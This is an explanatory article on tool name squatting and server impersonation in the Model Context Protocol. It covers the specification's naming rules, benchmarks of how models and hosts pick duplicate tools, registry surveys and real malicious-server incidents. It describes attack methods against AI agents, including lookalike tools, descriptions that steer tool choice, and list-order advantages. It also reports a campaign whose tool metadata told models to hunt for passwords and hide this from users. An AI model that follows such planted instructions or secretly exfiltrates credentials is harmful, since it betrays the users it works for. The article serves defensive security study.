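# Tool name squatting and name collision attacks in the Model Context Protocol

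## How agents find tools and how a name can mislead them

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications use tools provided by other people's software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024. Before then, a developer who wanted an assistant to read a calendar or query a database generally had to write a separate connection for each service. With MCP, somebody writes one program for the service, called an MCP server, and every application that follows the standard can use it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's developer kits, a fourfold increase within the year.

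The application at the other end, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor, is the host. A host connects to any number of servers, some on the user's own computer and some remote, shows their tools to a language model, and carries out the model's tool calls. The server supplies metadata for each tool, including a name, a description in ordinary language, and a definition of the inputs. The model uses this text to select a tool, and the server's operator can write almost anything in it.

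A name collision exists when two tools or two servers have the same name, by accident or by design. For example, two honest developers might each name a tool "search". In tool name squatting, an attacker deliberately gives a tool a name identical or deceptively similar to that of a trusted tool. In server impersonation, an attacker presents a whole server as another party's through its name, package, code repository or description. Squatting and impersonation often occur together, but either can happen alone.

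### One invoice, from registry to result

In a hypothetical example, a firm called Acme Billing runs a server named acme-billing, with a tool named create_invoice. An attacker publishes a second server, acme-billing-mcp, with a tool of the same name. A bookkeeper wants an assistant to bill a customer 1,200 euros for repairs.

The bookkeeper first needs a server, and probably looks for one in a registry, a catalog where people list and find MCP servers. In March 2025, when Anthropic had no official marketplace, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) counted 4,774 servers on MCP.so, the largest community site, and around 3,000 on each of the next three. The name acme-billing-mcp doesn't look suspicious, because many legitimate servers also end in -mcp. If the bookkeeper installs it instead of the real server, the attacker doesn't need a name collision. The host then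 has only one create_invoice tool, the attacker's, and every later step works as designed.

This is also where the attacker stands to gain most. A local server is a program on the bookkeeper's machine, and *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that such programs often run with the user's own privileges. If the bookkeeper enters a key to the billing account during setup, the attacker has it before a model has chosen any tool.

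Suppose instead that the bookkeeper already has the real server and later adds the attacker's. The attacker's server need not pose as Acme; it could be a currency converter that also offers create_invoice. The host sends each server a tools/list request, receives the tool definitions, and merges them into one list for the model. If the host stores tools under their bare names, it has room for only one create_invoice, and the later arrival may overwrite the earlier one, leaving the model with only the attacker's version. If the host keeps both entries, the model has to choose between them. Some developers add a prefix to each server's tool names. Agno's *Namespaced MCP tools prevent collisions in multi-server environments* (2025) announced an optional prefix for the company's agent framework. However the host handles names, if the attacker's entry survives the merge, the model receives its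 description, which can help the attacker even if the tool is never called.

The model then chooses which tool to call. The July 2026 revision of the specification, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model may find and call them based on its own judgment of the conversation. If two tools are both named create_invoice, the model has to tell them apart by the rest of their metadata, and the attacker wrote the metadata for one of them. Hou and colleagues tried a crude way to exploit this, using a tool description that included an instruction to prefer that tool. The client selected the tool more often, even when it was worse than its rival. They report this as an observation and give no rate.

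After the model picks the attacker's version, it fills in the arguments that the attacker's input definition lists. These would naturally include the customer's name, address and amount owed. But the definition can also list arguments that Acme's doesn't, such as a tax number or an account key, and the model may supply them if it has them.

The last step is dispatch, in which the host sends the chosen call to a particular server. The tools/call message contains the tool's name and arguments but has no field for the server, so the host must keep track of which server's tool the model chose. If the host looks up the tool by name alone, it can send the attacker a call that should have gone to Acme. A more capable model would not prevent this error, known as tool confusion, because the model has already chosen the correct tool.

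By either route, the attacker's server now has the invoice data and writes the reply. It might report success and do nothing, or it might forward the request to the real Acme service, so that a proper invoice appears, while keeping a copy or changing the bank details. *MCIP* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives about the simplest possible example, a fake body-mass calculator that takes the user's height and weight and never answers. The current specification also lets a server respond that it needs more input, and the host can then show the user a form containing the server's questions. A request for a billing password would then reach the bookkeeper through an application the bookkeeper trusts.

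A person could catch some of this. The specification recommends that hosts let a human see a tool call's inputs before they are sent and refuse the call. That helps less if the confirmation prompt shows only "create_invoice", because the two tools then look the same. The server also supplies the optional display title and icon, so Acme's logo doesn't prove that the tool is Acme's.

### The specification's rules on tool names

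Neither server in the example breaks a rule by offering create_invoice. Under the current Model Context Protocol specification, a tool's name should be unique within its own server, but it need not be unique across servers. Software that gathers tools from several servers may therefore find two with the same name. A note in the specification recommends having a way to tell them apart, such as putting a server identifier before each name. It advises against using the server's self-declared name for this, since two servers may declare the same one.

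These rules all use SHOULD, which marks a recommendation in specifications, rather than MUST, which marks a requirement. A host that merges tools by bare name goes against these recommendations but can still comply with the protocol.

The advice is fairly new. Model Context Protocol's *Specify Format for Tool Names*, the proposal behind the naming rules, starts from a problem that involves no attacker. MCP had no standard format for tool names, and developers were using different separators and conventions. In the November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the naming rules include uniqueness within a server but are not followed by a note on collisions between servers. The July 2026 text adds one, and the draft of the next revision on the official Model Context Protocol site keeps it unchanged.

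The rules on characters in tool names help a little. Names should contain only unaccented Latin letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots, so a host that enforces this blocks letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones. It would still accept createInvoice, create-invoice and Create_Invoice, and treat them as different names because names are case-sensitive.

Since the July 2026 revision, a server should also state its identity in every result it returns, according to the list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026). This comes too late for the bookkeeper, because the server already has the invoice data by the time it returns a result, and the server declares that identity itself.

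### Poisoned tools, rug pulls and lookalike packages

Tool poisoning and rug pulls are often listed with name attacks, but they work differently. In tool poisoning, the attacker places misleading instructions in a tool's metadata. The attack works if the model follows those instructions, and the tool's name may be entirely original. In a rug pull, the tool behaves well until the user has approved it, then changes. This is easier than it should be because the protocol allows a server's tools to change over time and, according to Shen and colleagues, current clients do not alert users when a definition changes.

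An attacker has good reason to combine these methods. The copied name gets the false create_invoice tool considered, a slanted description makes it more likely to be chosen, and several months of correctly forwarding each invoice to Acme give nobody a reason to look closely. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) describes another combination, which it calls "tool squatting amplification". A lookalike tool (the paper's example is git_clone_secure) receives a single call and returns new instructions for the model in its reply. Those instructions can give the attacker influence over later calls, including calls to genuine tools.

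Tool name squatting resembles typosquatting, an older attack in which someone uploads a software package under a name that a hurried developer might type by mistake or misread. Shen and colleagues call the tool version "the typosquatting of the agentic era". The comparison is nearly exact at installation, because users often get MCP servers from the same public package libraries, npm and PyPI, and a person makes the mistake in both cases. The suffix in acme-billing-mcp is an example of affix-squatting, which means adding or changing a conventional prefix or suffix to imitate an existing package name.

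The comparison with package managers is weaker after installation. A package manager fetches the exact name the developer wrote down every time, while a model chooses a tool again at each request, based on meaning as well as spelling. Shen and colleagues pair a legitimate tool, create_support_ticket, with an impostor named generate_support_incident. A developer wouldn't mistype the first name as the second, but a model asked to open a support ticket could reasonably choose either.

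### The threat analyses and their vocabulary

Much of the early writing on these attacks consists of threat analyses, which examine what an attacker could do at each point in the protocol. Hou and colleagues published one of the first, in March 2025, and divided the naming problem by when it arises. Server name collision arises during server creation, when a user picks mcp-github while looking for github-mcp. Tool name conflicts arise during operation, as when a false send_email tool diverts the message to an attacker. In May 2025, Jing and colleagues made the same distinction, using the terms "server name overlapping" for the problem during configuration and "function overlapping" for the one during use. They classify both as confusion about the recipient. That classification seems right, and it covers all four steps of the invoice example.

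*Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting* (Narajala, Huang and Habler, 2025) appeared between those two papers. It models the term "tool squatting" on domain squatting but defines it very broadly, as any deceptive registration or representation of a tool, capability or resource that is meant to mislead agents or exploit the way they discover tools. This definition includes attacks that involve no false name. In the first of the paper's two worked examples, an insider rewrites the description of a real tool on a real server so that sales data also goes to an outside address. The second is closer to impersonation, with a rogue administrator registering a malicious server as a code analyzer. The broad definition suits the paper's proposed defence, a registry controlled by administrators, because such a registry would vet descriptions too, but it makes "tool squatting" a poor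 label for counting copied names.

The 2026 taxonomies are larger. Shen and colleagues list 38 categories of threat. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe 49 attacks and sort them by which part of the system should stop each one. They assign both server-name and tool-name squatting to the registry and supply chain. This fits a false catalog entry much better than a lookup error inside the host, because the host would still send the call to the wrong server even if both servers had passed through a registry honestly.

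"Tool shadowing" is the term that needs the most care, because it is used for different attacks. In Shen and colleagues' category MCP-13, it means name spoofing. Their next category, MCP-14, is "cross-server tool shadowing", which they describe in two ways. In the summary table, a malicious server overrides a trusted tool through a name conflict. The detailed entry describes an attack with no name conflict, in which a weather server's metadata contains an instruction that leads the model to add a hidden recipient whenever it uses another server's email tool. This works even if nobody calls the weather server's tool. Rostamzadeh and colleagues use "tool shadowing" only for imitating a tool's name and description, and classify the weather-server case as a "cross-origin violation". The distinction matters in practice because a unique prefix on every tool would keep two create_invoice entries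 apart but would not stop the weather server's attack.

Work of this kind can show that an attack is possible, but not how often a model or host calls the wrong tool or how often anyone has attempted such an attack. Anyone can confirm from the specification, without an experiment, that two servers may offer the same tool name and that a tools/call message has no field for the intended server. Rostamzadeh and colleagues state that they classify attacks by trust boundaries and ownership, regardless of frequency or success rate. Jing and colleagues built a benchmark with 209 synthetic cases of function overlapping, but they limited it to the interaction phase, so they define server name overlapping without providing test cases for it.

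Shen and colleagues set a stricter condition, keeping a category only if they found documented evidence that someone had carried out the attack, in a laboratory or outside it. This improves on speculation, but some of the evidence is for a different, related attack. They count community reports of poisoned tool descriptions in two registries, Smithery and Glama, as support for tool name squatting too, although a poisoned description doesn't show that anyone copied a name. Measuring success rates requires controlled tests, such as the benchmark MCPSecBench, and showing that attackers actually use name squatting requires evidence from registries and incidents.

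## Tests of hosts and models given duplicate or lookalike tools

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPSECBENCH*, tested name squatting on three commercial hosts: Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and Cursor 2.3.29 on its default settings. These results come from the February 2026 revision of the benchmark, which was first posted in August 2025. Two of the benchmark's 17 attacks concern names. In one, a malicious tool has nearly the same name as a genuine tool, and in the other, a malicious server imitates a trusted server's name. Without added protection, both attacks succeeded in all 15 runs on each host.

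Fifteen successes in 15 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 100% for the true success rate. If the true rate were 78%, 15 straight successes would still happen about one time in 40. The interval applies only to repeats of the same staged attack, and a different pair of tools could give a different rate.

### How much of the 100% is due to the name

It is harder to say what these runs measured. Yang and colleagues write that the hosts "consistently selected the malicious variant based on name similarity", but a Cursor log they print doesn't fit this. It shows two tools for computing a file's signature, mcp_check_compute and mcp_mali_compute_, with identical descriptions. The model used the first and, when the user asked why, answered that the choice was arbitrary. mcp_check_compute was probably the genuine tool, since "mali" seems to mark the malicious server.

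A model's explanation of its own choice is weak evidence of the cause. But if each choice had been a coin flip, 15 impostors in a row would come up only about once in 33,000 attempts, so something must have favored the impostor in the scored runs. List order is a good candidate, given the results of later tests. The resemblance between the names is a very unlikely cause, because no lookalike can match the genuine tool's name better than the genuine name itself.

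In the server-name test, the malicious server had to get a file called c.log wrongly marked as secure, and it succeeded on all three hosts. In the logged Cursor example, the model had three signature-checking tools and chose one whose description told it to prefer that tool for a.log and leave other files alone. The model used it for c.log anyway. This is tool poisoning, although the model didn't follow the instruction exactly. The 100% success rate can't be attributed to the imitated server name, because Yang and colleagues report no runs with that name and without the instruction.

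Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, reported a much lower attack success rate for lookalike names, averaging 14.62% over ten models, with 0% for GPT-5. They made each lookalike by adding a suffix such as _v1 to a genuine tool's name. But a run counted as a success only if the model called the lookalike and then followed a harmful instruction in the lookalike's fake error message. GPT-5 followed such messages in only 1.31% of runs when they came without a lookalike name, so its 0% is almost no evidence about whether it would call a lookalike tool.

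DeepSeek-V3.1 obeyed fake errors in 85.25% of runs when that attack ran alone, but in only 13.75% when the error came from a lookalike tool. It either usually chose the original tool or fell back on it after the error. Pairing the same fake error with promotional wording in the description succeeded about twice as often as pairing it with the suffix, at 30.38% on average.

### Two add-on protections

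Yang and colleagues repeated their attacks with two existing protections in place. MCIP, which Jing and colleagues developed, has a second model judge each tool call. FAN (Firewalled-Agentic-Networks) relies mainly on fixed rules. The table gives the share of runs in which each attack still succeeded.

| Attack and host | No protection | With MCIP | With FAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name, Claude Desktop | 100% | 100% | 100% |
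| Tool name, OpenAI | 100% | 40% | 66.7% |
| Tool name, Cursor | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Server name, Claude Desktop | 100% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Server name, OpenAI | 100% | 93.3% | 0% |
| Server name, Cursor | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The protections helped almost exclusively on OpenAI. FAN stopped every server-name attack there and none on the other two hosts. In 15 tool-name runs each on OpenAI, MCIP let through six attacks and FAN ten, a gap too small to rank them. Yang and colleagues suggest that the protections work partly by helping the host's own model recognize bad inputs, rather than by blocking calls from outside. That would explain why the same add-on can work on one host but not on another.

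The paper's summary of the protections lists MCIP as stopping 2.2% of server-name attacks, which would be one run in 45, but the host-by-host refusal rates average 6.7%, or three in 45. The two sets of figures agree for FAN on server-name attacks and for both protections on tool-name attacks. MCIP stopped almost no server-name attacks by either figure.

Zhang and colleagues tested MCIP against all 12 of their attack types, most of which have nothing to do with names. Average attack success fell from 40.35% to 28.69%, but the share of user tasks completed under attack also fell, from 56.5% to 48.91%.

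### Cursor's misdirected calls

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, used OpenAI's logs to compare the tool a model named with the tool the host then called. They tested Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, except that Claude Desktop offered only the Claude model. They ran each experiment five times with each pair of host and model.

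The researchers found tool confusion in only one host, Cursor. Two test servers each offered a tool named send_email and returned different confirmation messages to show which one had run. Cursor prefixed each tool's name with its server's name, so the model saw two distinct names and could choose between them. But when Cursor called the tool, it ignored the prefix and used whichever send_email came first in its tool list.

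Five runs are weak evidence for a rate, and Li and Gao say they repeated the tests to show that an attack is feasible. But five runs are stronger evidence about this error than they would be about a model's choice, because a lookup rule in ordinary software should give the same result every time.

Cursor listed tools in the order that their servers appeared in the user's configuration file, so that order determined which server received calls to a duplicated tool name. Suppose the bookkeeper from the invoice example had installed Acme's server first and the attacker's currency converter later. Even if the converter's description had led the model to choose the attacker's create_invoice, Cursor would have sent the call to Acme, but only because Acme's entry happened to come first. If the entries had been reversed, the attacker would have received every invoice, including those for which the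 model had correctly chosen Acme.

An attacker would therefore want to get a server installed early, perhaps a useful one whose tools have common names, or to publish setup instructions that list its server first in the file. In the log that Li and Gao print, the error happened to be harmless because the model chose the tool on their experimental server and the call went to the server labelled as the victim.

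Li and Gao sent Cursor their server code, configurations and screenshots. Cursor acknowledged the behavior and classed it as a functional issue. That understates the problem when the first server in the file belongs to an attacker, though it is a fair description when two honest servers happen to share a name. The paper reports no fix, and it is unclear whether current versions of Cursor still behave this way.

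The prefixed names in Yang and colleagues' log suggest that their server-name test gave Cursor two tools called "check", one on a server named check and one on a server named checks. If version 2.3.29 still ignored prefixes, some of Cursor's failures may have occurred because it called the wrong server's tool after the model had chosen the right one.

A more careful model might notice that two tools are suspiciously alike and ask the user which server to use, but the host could still send the call to the wrong server. Correct dispatch doesn't help if the model picks the impostor.

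Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested seven hosts against poisoned tool metadata, but not duplicate names. Six of the hosts used Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet their security outcomes differed. They also found that the approval windows in Claude Desktop and Cline made users scroll sideways to see a call's full inputs, which makes it easy to approve a bad call.

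### Names, descriptions and inputs tested separately

Yang and colleagues and Li and Gao tested models that newer ones have since replaced. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani, 2026) tested several of the newer models. A genuine server offered data_fetch_and_store, which fetches a dataset and saves it, and an attacker's server offered a rival tool. To separate the effects of the rival's name, description and input definition, the researchers varied them in 12 combinations and ran each combination 50 times per model. The percentages below show how often each model chose the attacker's tool in six of those combinations.

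| What the attacker's tool had in common with the genuine one | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Name and compatible inputs | 0 | 28 | 60 | 12 | 40 |
| Name and description | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Description and compatible inputs | 0 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Name, description and compatible inputs | 6 | 100 | 84 | 100 | 100 |
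| Compatible inputs and a description with added claims of approval | 0 | 50 | 42 | 4 | 20 |

A copied name was almost useless by itself but could be decisive in combination with other copied features. When the attacker had already copied the description and offered compatible inputs, copying the name as well raised the attacker's success rate from 0% to 100% on GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.7 Max. The input definition made a similar difference, and Anbiaee and colleagues call it the strongest common amplifier. An attacker can sometimes succeed without the name (last row). When the description claimed that the tool was, for example, officially verified, a tool with an unrelated name won between 4% and 50% of runs on four of the five models. Copying the name as well raised the rates on those four to between 70% and 100%.

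Half of the requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider, but three models still chose the attacker's tool in every run. When faced with the full copy, Claude Sonnet 5 instead asked the user for clarification in 94% of runs. That is much better than silently choosing the wrong tool, but the user then has to know which server is the trusted one.

Anbiaee and colleagues also let the attacker offer up to ten tools at once, with near-duplicate names where the system didn't permit exact duplicates. With several malicious tools, copying only the name succeeded in 28% of GPT-5.4 runs, up from 4% with one tool in the same experiment. But when the attacker copied the name and used compatible inputs, the success rate against DeepSeek V3 fell from 28% to zero as the number of malicious tools rose from one to ten.

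Like Yang and colleagues' results, the 100% results don't explain why models picked the attacker's tool. If two tools have the same name and description and both accept the request, nothing in that metadata favors the attacker's. A model choosing at random would pick it about half the time, so 50 picks out of 50 suggest that it had some other fixed advantage. That advantage may be its position in the list, but Anbiaee and colleagues don't report which tool came first.

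### The advantage of being listed first

Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, gave five models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, sets of two, three or five tools that could all do the job. The tools in each set differed in one respect: server name, tool name, description or input definition. To control for list order, they rotated the tools so that each appeared equally often in each position.

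Tool names had little effect, with only 6 of 29 estimates distinguishable from zero. Server names mattered more often, in 19 of 29 cases, but they mattered less than input definitions and sometimes had opposite effects on different models. When two order-placing tools differed only in their server or tool names, all five models chose the first one listed in 92% to 100% of trials.

The input definition was the strongest influence. Renaming an email tool's "to" field "recipient_id" cut the tool's share of selections to between 1% and 10%, probably because the name suggests an internal identifier and the user had given an email address. Renaming the field "receiver" left the tool competitive. The effect of "recipient_id" largely disappeared when both tools explained their fields. If a genuine tool has an awkward input definition, an attacker could therefore gain more by writing a clearer one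 than by copying it exactly. The model could then choose the attacker's tool wherever it appears in the list.

List order matters less when the tools differ in a way relevant to the request. When the user asked to copy someone in on an email and only one tool had a field for this, all five models chose that tool even when it was listed second. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern. When the listings were identical, two of its models chose the first tool more often than the second, by 72 percentage points. For one of those models, the gap vanished when a coverage limit made one tool the clear choice. In another condition, that model strongly favored the second position. *BiasBusters* (2025) had already found position bias in older models choosing among equivalent tools. Rewording the system prompt changed which tools a model favored but didn't remove the bias.

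These findings offer a plausible explanation for the perfect scores, which is that a thorough copy gives the model little basis for choosing between the tools, so list order decides. If so, swapping the order of the two tools in Anbiaee and colleagues' experiment could turn many of the attacker's wins into losses, but nobody has reported that test. In Cursor as Li and Gao described it, an early place in the configuration file could have helped an attacker twice, first when the model chose a tool and then when Cursor dispatched the call.

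Li and colleagues did not test malicious tools, and the host never carried out the selected calls. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could. With it on, a model may rely less on the tools' order when choosing between them.

Staged tests like these also assume that the user has connected both the genuine tool and a close copy. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) probed 400 servers drawn at random from a registry census of 24,135 and found no near-duplicate tool descriptions by different authors. Close copies therefore don't seem to be common in the registry. But such a sample could easily miss a targeted impostor, because a draw of 400 would rarely include both a particular server and its copy.

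## What registry measurements and real incidents show

Afsar's sample was small, but other researchers have surveyed whole registries. Li and Gao collected 67,057 server listings from six registries in June and July 2025. Four of these registries (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP) are indexes that link to code stored elsewhere, almost always on GitHub. The other two, Smithery and npm, store the code themselves. Some listings lead to the same repository, so the total counts some repositories more than once.

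### Similar names

npm has no category for MCP servers, so Li and Gao took the packages with "mcp" in their names and kept those built on a known MCP developer kit. They then grouped packages whose names differ only in a conventional prefix or suffix, as weather-mcp and weather-mcp-server would. They found 408 groups. In 80.6% of these, or about 329, the packages had different maintainers, so someone who remembers the main part of a name but not the ending could easily install a stranger's package.

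These figures show the opportunity for affix-squatting, not how often it happens. Li and Gao don't report checking the groups for malicious code or for signs that one developer was imitating another. Honest developers would produce many such groups because they usually name a server after what it works with. For example, two developers could independently choose a name like mcp-image-server, which is one of the paper's examples.

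UpGuard (2026), a security vendor that sells brand-impersonation detection, searched four registries for 43 brand names taken from verified servers. For every official server, it found between 3 and 15 unverified ones using the same brand name, and together these made up 10% to 16% of all listings. A search for HubSpot returned nine remote servers, one of which was HubSpot's own. UpGuard calls the rest lookalikes, but a shared name doesn't by itself show intent to impersonate, since a hobbyist who writes a HubSpot connector more or less has to put HubSpot in the name.

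The lack of a verification badge doesn't separate impostors from hobbyists, because most servers don't have one. Only 8% of the 847 Smithery servers that UpGuard sampled had an "official" badge. Similarly, *Your AI Can Be Given Secret Instructions in Plain English*, from another vendor, Island, found that 92% of packages with an identifiable owner had no match to a GitHub-verified organization.

UpGuard also looked at 18,000 settings files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found server names that were slight variations on other names. Most differed only in capitalization, though some looked like typing errors. UpGuard overstates the evidence in treating these names as proof that users make the mistakes typosquatting depends on. In the configuration format that Li and Gao describe, a command or web address determines which server runs, so a user can misspell the name beside it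 and still get the right server. UpGuard reports no case in which a misspelling led someone to a malicious server.

None of these counts covers copied tools. Afsar looked for them and found none by different authors, but only 195 of the 400 servers started. The comparison also used each tool's name and description together, so it would probably have missed a tool with a copied name and a rewritten description. Such tools sometimes won in Anbiaee and colleagues' tests.

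### The right name under a new owner

Careful reading can catch a lookalike name, but not a change of owner when the name stays the same. Li and Gao describe two ways a name can change owners on GitHub.

One attack becomes possible when a developer deletes their GitHub account. The registry still lists the server, and GitHub makes the account name available again after 90 days. Anyone can then register the name, recreate the repository and receive the visitors who follow the registry's old link. Li and Gao found 1,379 dead links in the four indexes, and in 212 of those cases the account no longer existed.

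The other begins when a developer renames an account. GitHub redirects the old links, so they keep working and nobody has much reason to update the registry. But the old account name is free for someone else to claim. If they recreate the repository under it, the redirect ends and the old link leads to their code. Li and Gao found 304 such cases. In 139 of them, a server of the same name was also listed under the new account, so a user could see two identical names, one of them open to takeover.

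Li and Gao asked GitHub whether each account existed and treated "not found" as free to claim. This method missed any account an attacker had already claimed, because GitHub would have reported that it existed. The 212 and 304 therefore count opportunities for takeover, and the number of completed takeovers is unknown.

An attacker may be able to alter a genuine server without its repository changing owner. Li and Gao searched 5,659 setup examples on mcp.so and found nine GitHub access tokens that developers had pasted in by mistake. Five were still valid in July 2025, and anyone holding one of them could have altered the genuine server in its own repository. When Li and Gao later repeated the search, they found only one token, which had expired.

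Remote servers have the same weakness in their web addresses. OX Security, another vendor, reviewed 15,465 servers from five registries and described the results in *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article it contributed to The Hacker News. The servers shared 5,095 distinct hostnames, of which 2.3%, or roughly 117, no longer worked. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. A new owner would receive requests from every agent still set up to call the old address, without anyone installing anything. The article doesn't report whether any such agents remained.

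*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) is an academic census of the official MCP registry, covering 21,643 servers as of August 2026. UpGuard put the registry's size at about 1,000 servers in April, so its percentages may already be out of date. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version. For 40.6% of these servers, at least one change was "silent", meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed.

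Most of these servers had only rewritten their descriptions, as honest developers often do, so that percentage sounds worse than it is. It is more worrying that 370 servers, or 4.2%, moved their remote endpoint to a different host while keeping the same registry name. Kraishan doesn't call these moves malicious and thinks most were routine migrations. But neither the registry nor the user's host application can distinguish a migration from a takeover, and the protocol doesn't notify people who have already installed the server that its endpoint has moved.

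### Incidents in which a person installed the wrong server

In September 2025, Koi Security disclosed that the npm package postmark-mcp was malicious. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, called it the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Postmark, an email delivery service, had nothing to do with the package. According to Postmark's statement, the attacker "built trust over 15 versions" and then, in version 1.0.16, added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a record in a public database of malicious packages, lists the same version number.

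Koi's researchers noted in ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* that the attacker copied the code from Postmark's genuine GitHub repository, added a line and published the result on npm under the repository's exact name. Postmark had not published its server on npm, so the name was available. This was server impersonation followed by a rug pull. The attack required no mistake by the model, since the tool it called did send the email.

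The 15 clean versions may have been published within about two days. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to September 15 and the malicious version to September 17. If those dates are right, the clean versions gave the package a mature-looking version number rather than a long clean history. Paubox reports 1,643 downloads before npm removed the package, but that count doesn't show how many people sent email through it.

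A case from June 2026 is closer to the affix-squatting that Li and Gao had in mind. The official package for connecting to GitHub was @modelcontextprotocol/server-github, where the part before the slash, called a scope, identifies the publisher. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026), someone published mcp-server-github, without a scope, to catch people looking for the official one. Its code ran during installation and sent out details of the user's computer, so the attack didn't require a host to start the server or a model to read its metadata.

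A scope identifies the publisher only if the registry checks who is using it. On ClawHub, a non-MCP registry of plugins and skills for AI agents, researchers at Manifold Security found 23 plugins from unrelated accounts under the official-looking scopes @openclaw and @clawhub, as Underhill (2026) reports in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*. All 23 could run code, but Manifold reviewed them by hand and found nothing malicious, so a count of misleading names can overstate the number of attacks. The registry made changes after the disclosure, according to Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps*.

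Other attackers have put more work into looking established than into the name. The security company Straiker found that a copy of a server for the Oura health-tracking ring, containing credential-stealing malware, had reached legitimate MCP registries. The attackers first built a network of fake GitHub accounts that vouched for one another. According to Security Affairs' *SmartLoader hackers clone Oura MCP project to spread StealC malware*, they left the original author out of the malicious version's repository to avoid scrutiny, then submitted that version to registries where developers would search for Oura.

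In the most recent case, the security firm Apiiro reported fake servers for two crypto exchanges, Lighter and Aster, on November 26, 2026. The servers offered to check a trader's volume and points. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reports that in Apiiro's test on Windows, the malware started before the agent's first tool call, so asking the user to approve that call would not have stopped it. Apiiro found no planted instructions to the model. For the attack to work, the user had to find the repository, copy it and point an agent at it.

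The attackers manipulated GitHub's search to attract users, and one of their repositories came first in 18 of Apiiro's 54 test searches. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 looked as if they had been created in batches. The attackers' wallets had received about $49,900 since February from the whole operation, which had 36 live repositories, only two of them MCP servers. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), GitHub had removed 17 of the 36 by the day of the report, and none of the attack went through npm or PyPI, where package scanners might have caught it.

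Some malicious servers don't seem to depend on a borrowed name. *3 Malicious MCP servers found on PyPI* (Korolevski, 2025) describes three packages, downloaded about 1,600 times in total, that gave the attacker remote control of the machine. The documentation openly stated that the server ran system commands and connected to an outside address when it started.

### Attacks that involved the model's judgment

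Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes the closest thing to a real case of a model picking an impostor. Island, which sells a browser for companies, traced about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories to one operation. More than 800 of them posed as MCP servers or skills (add-on capabilities for agents), and these appeared more than 600 times in public catalogs. The name of one account behind them differed from a real developer's by a single character.

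Island then asked AI assistants to find tools without giving them any links. When asked for a free Walmart MCP server, Gemini listed a malicious repository first, and ChatGPT called the same repository the best place to start. When asked to find a skill, Claude Code recommended a harmless one, but in one run it also passed on the installation instructions for a malicious alternative. In other runs, it noticed the alternative's suspicious contents and refused to recommend it.

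The models selected an attacker's software from search results, before the user had installed anything, and the user still had to download and run it. That differs from choosing between two create_invoice tools that are already connected. Island doesn't say how many runs it made or identify any victim infected through an assistant's recommendation.

Another campaign directly targeted a model's use of tools. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), written for the security firm Pillar, describes a GitHub account that sent 23 proposed changes to other people's projects within 74 minutes in August 2026. Most would have added the attacker's server to a project's configuration. The server offered two ordinary tools, format_text and summarize. After three tool calls, it began returning metadata containing instructions for the model to look for passwords and keys and to hide this from the user. No project had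 merged any of the changes when Pillar reviewed them. This was tool poisoning with a delayed start, and it didn't require a name collision.

None of these reports describes a real-world attack in which a model chose an attacker's duplicate over the genuine tool, or in which a host sent a call to the wrong server, as Cursor did in Li and Gao's experiment. In the known cases that reached users, the attacker deceived the person who installed the server or won their trust, and the attack then worked without anything choosing the wrong tool. There may be unpublished cases.

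Attackers may have little use for duplicate tools. Someone who has persuaded a user to run a local server already has a program on the user's machine. A duplicate is more useful to the operator of a remote server, who can't read the user's files directly but could receive data meant for another service.

Such an attack would also be hard to detect. Two tools collide only when one user connects both servers, so a scan that examines servers one at a time would miss the collision. Kraishan found that none of the official registry's 72,606 version records includes tool definitions, so the registry can't reveal collisions either. Kraishan's scanner recovered tool definitions from the source code of only 4,238 repositories. It found no openly poisoned definitions, but the study did not look for copied names. Reading a remote server's public code may not help, since the operator can run different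 code.

The victim might not notice anything. Three of the four hosts that Li and Gao tested hid tool call details by default, and the attacker may have forwarded the request to the real service. A victim who did discover a leak would probably report a malicious server, perhaps without mentioning that two tools had the same name.

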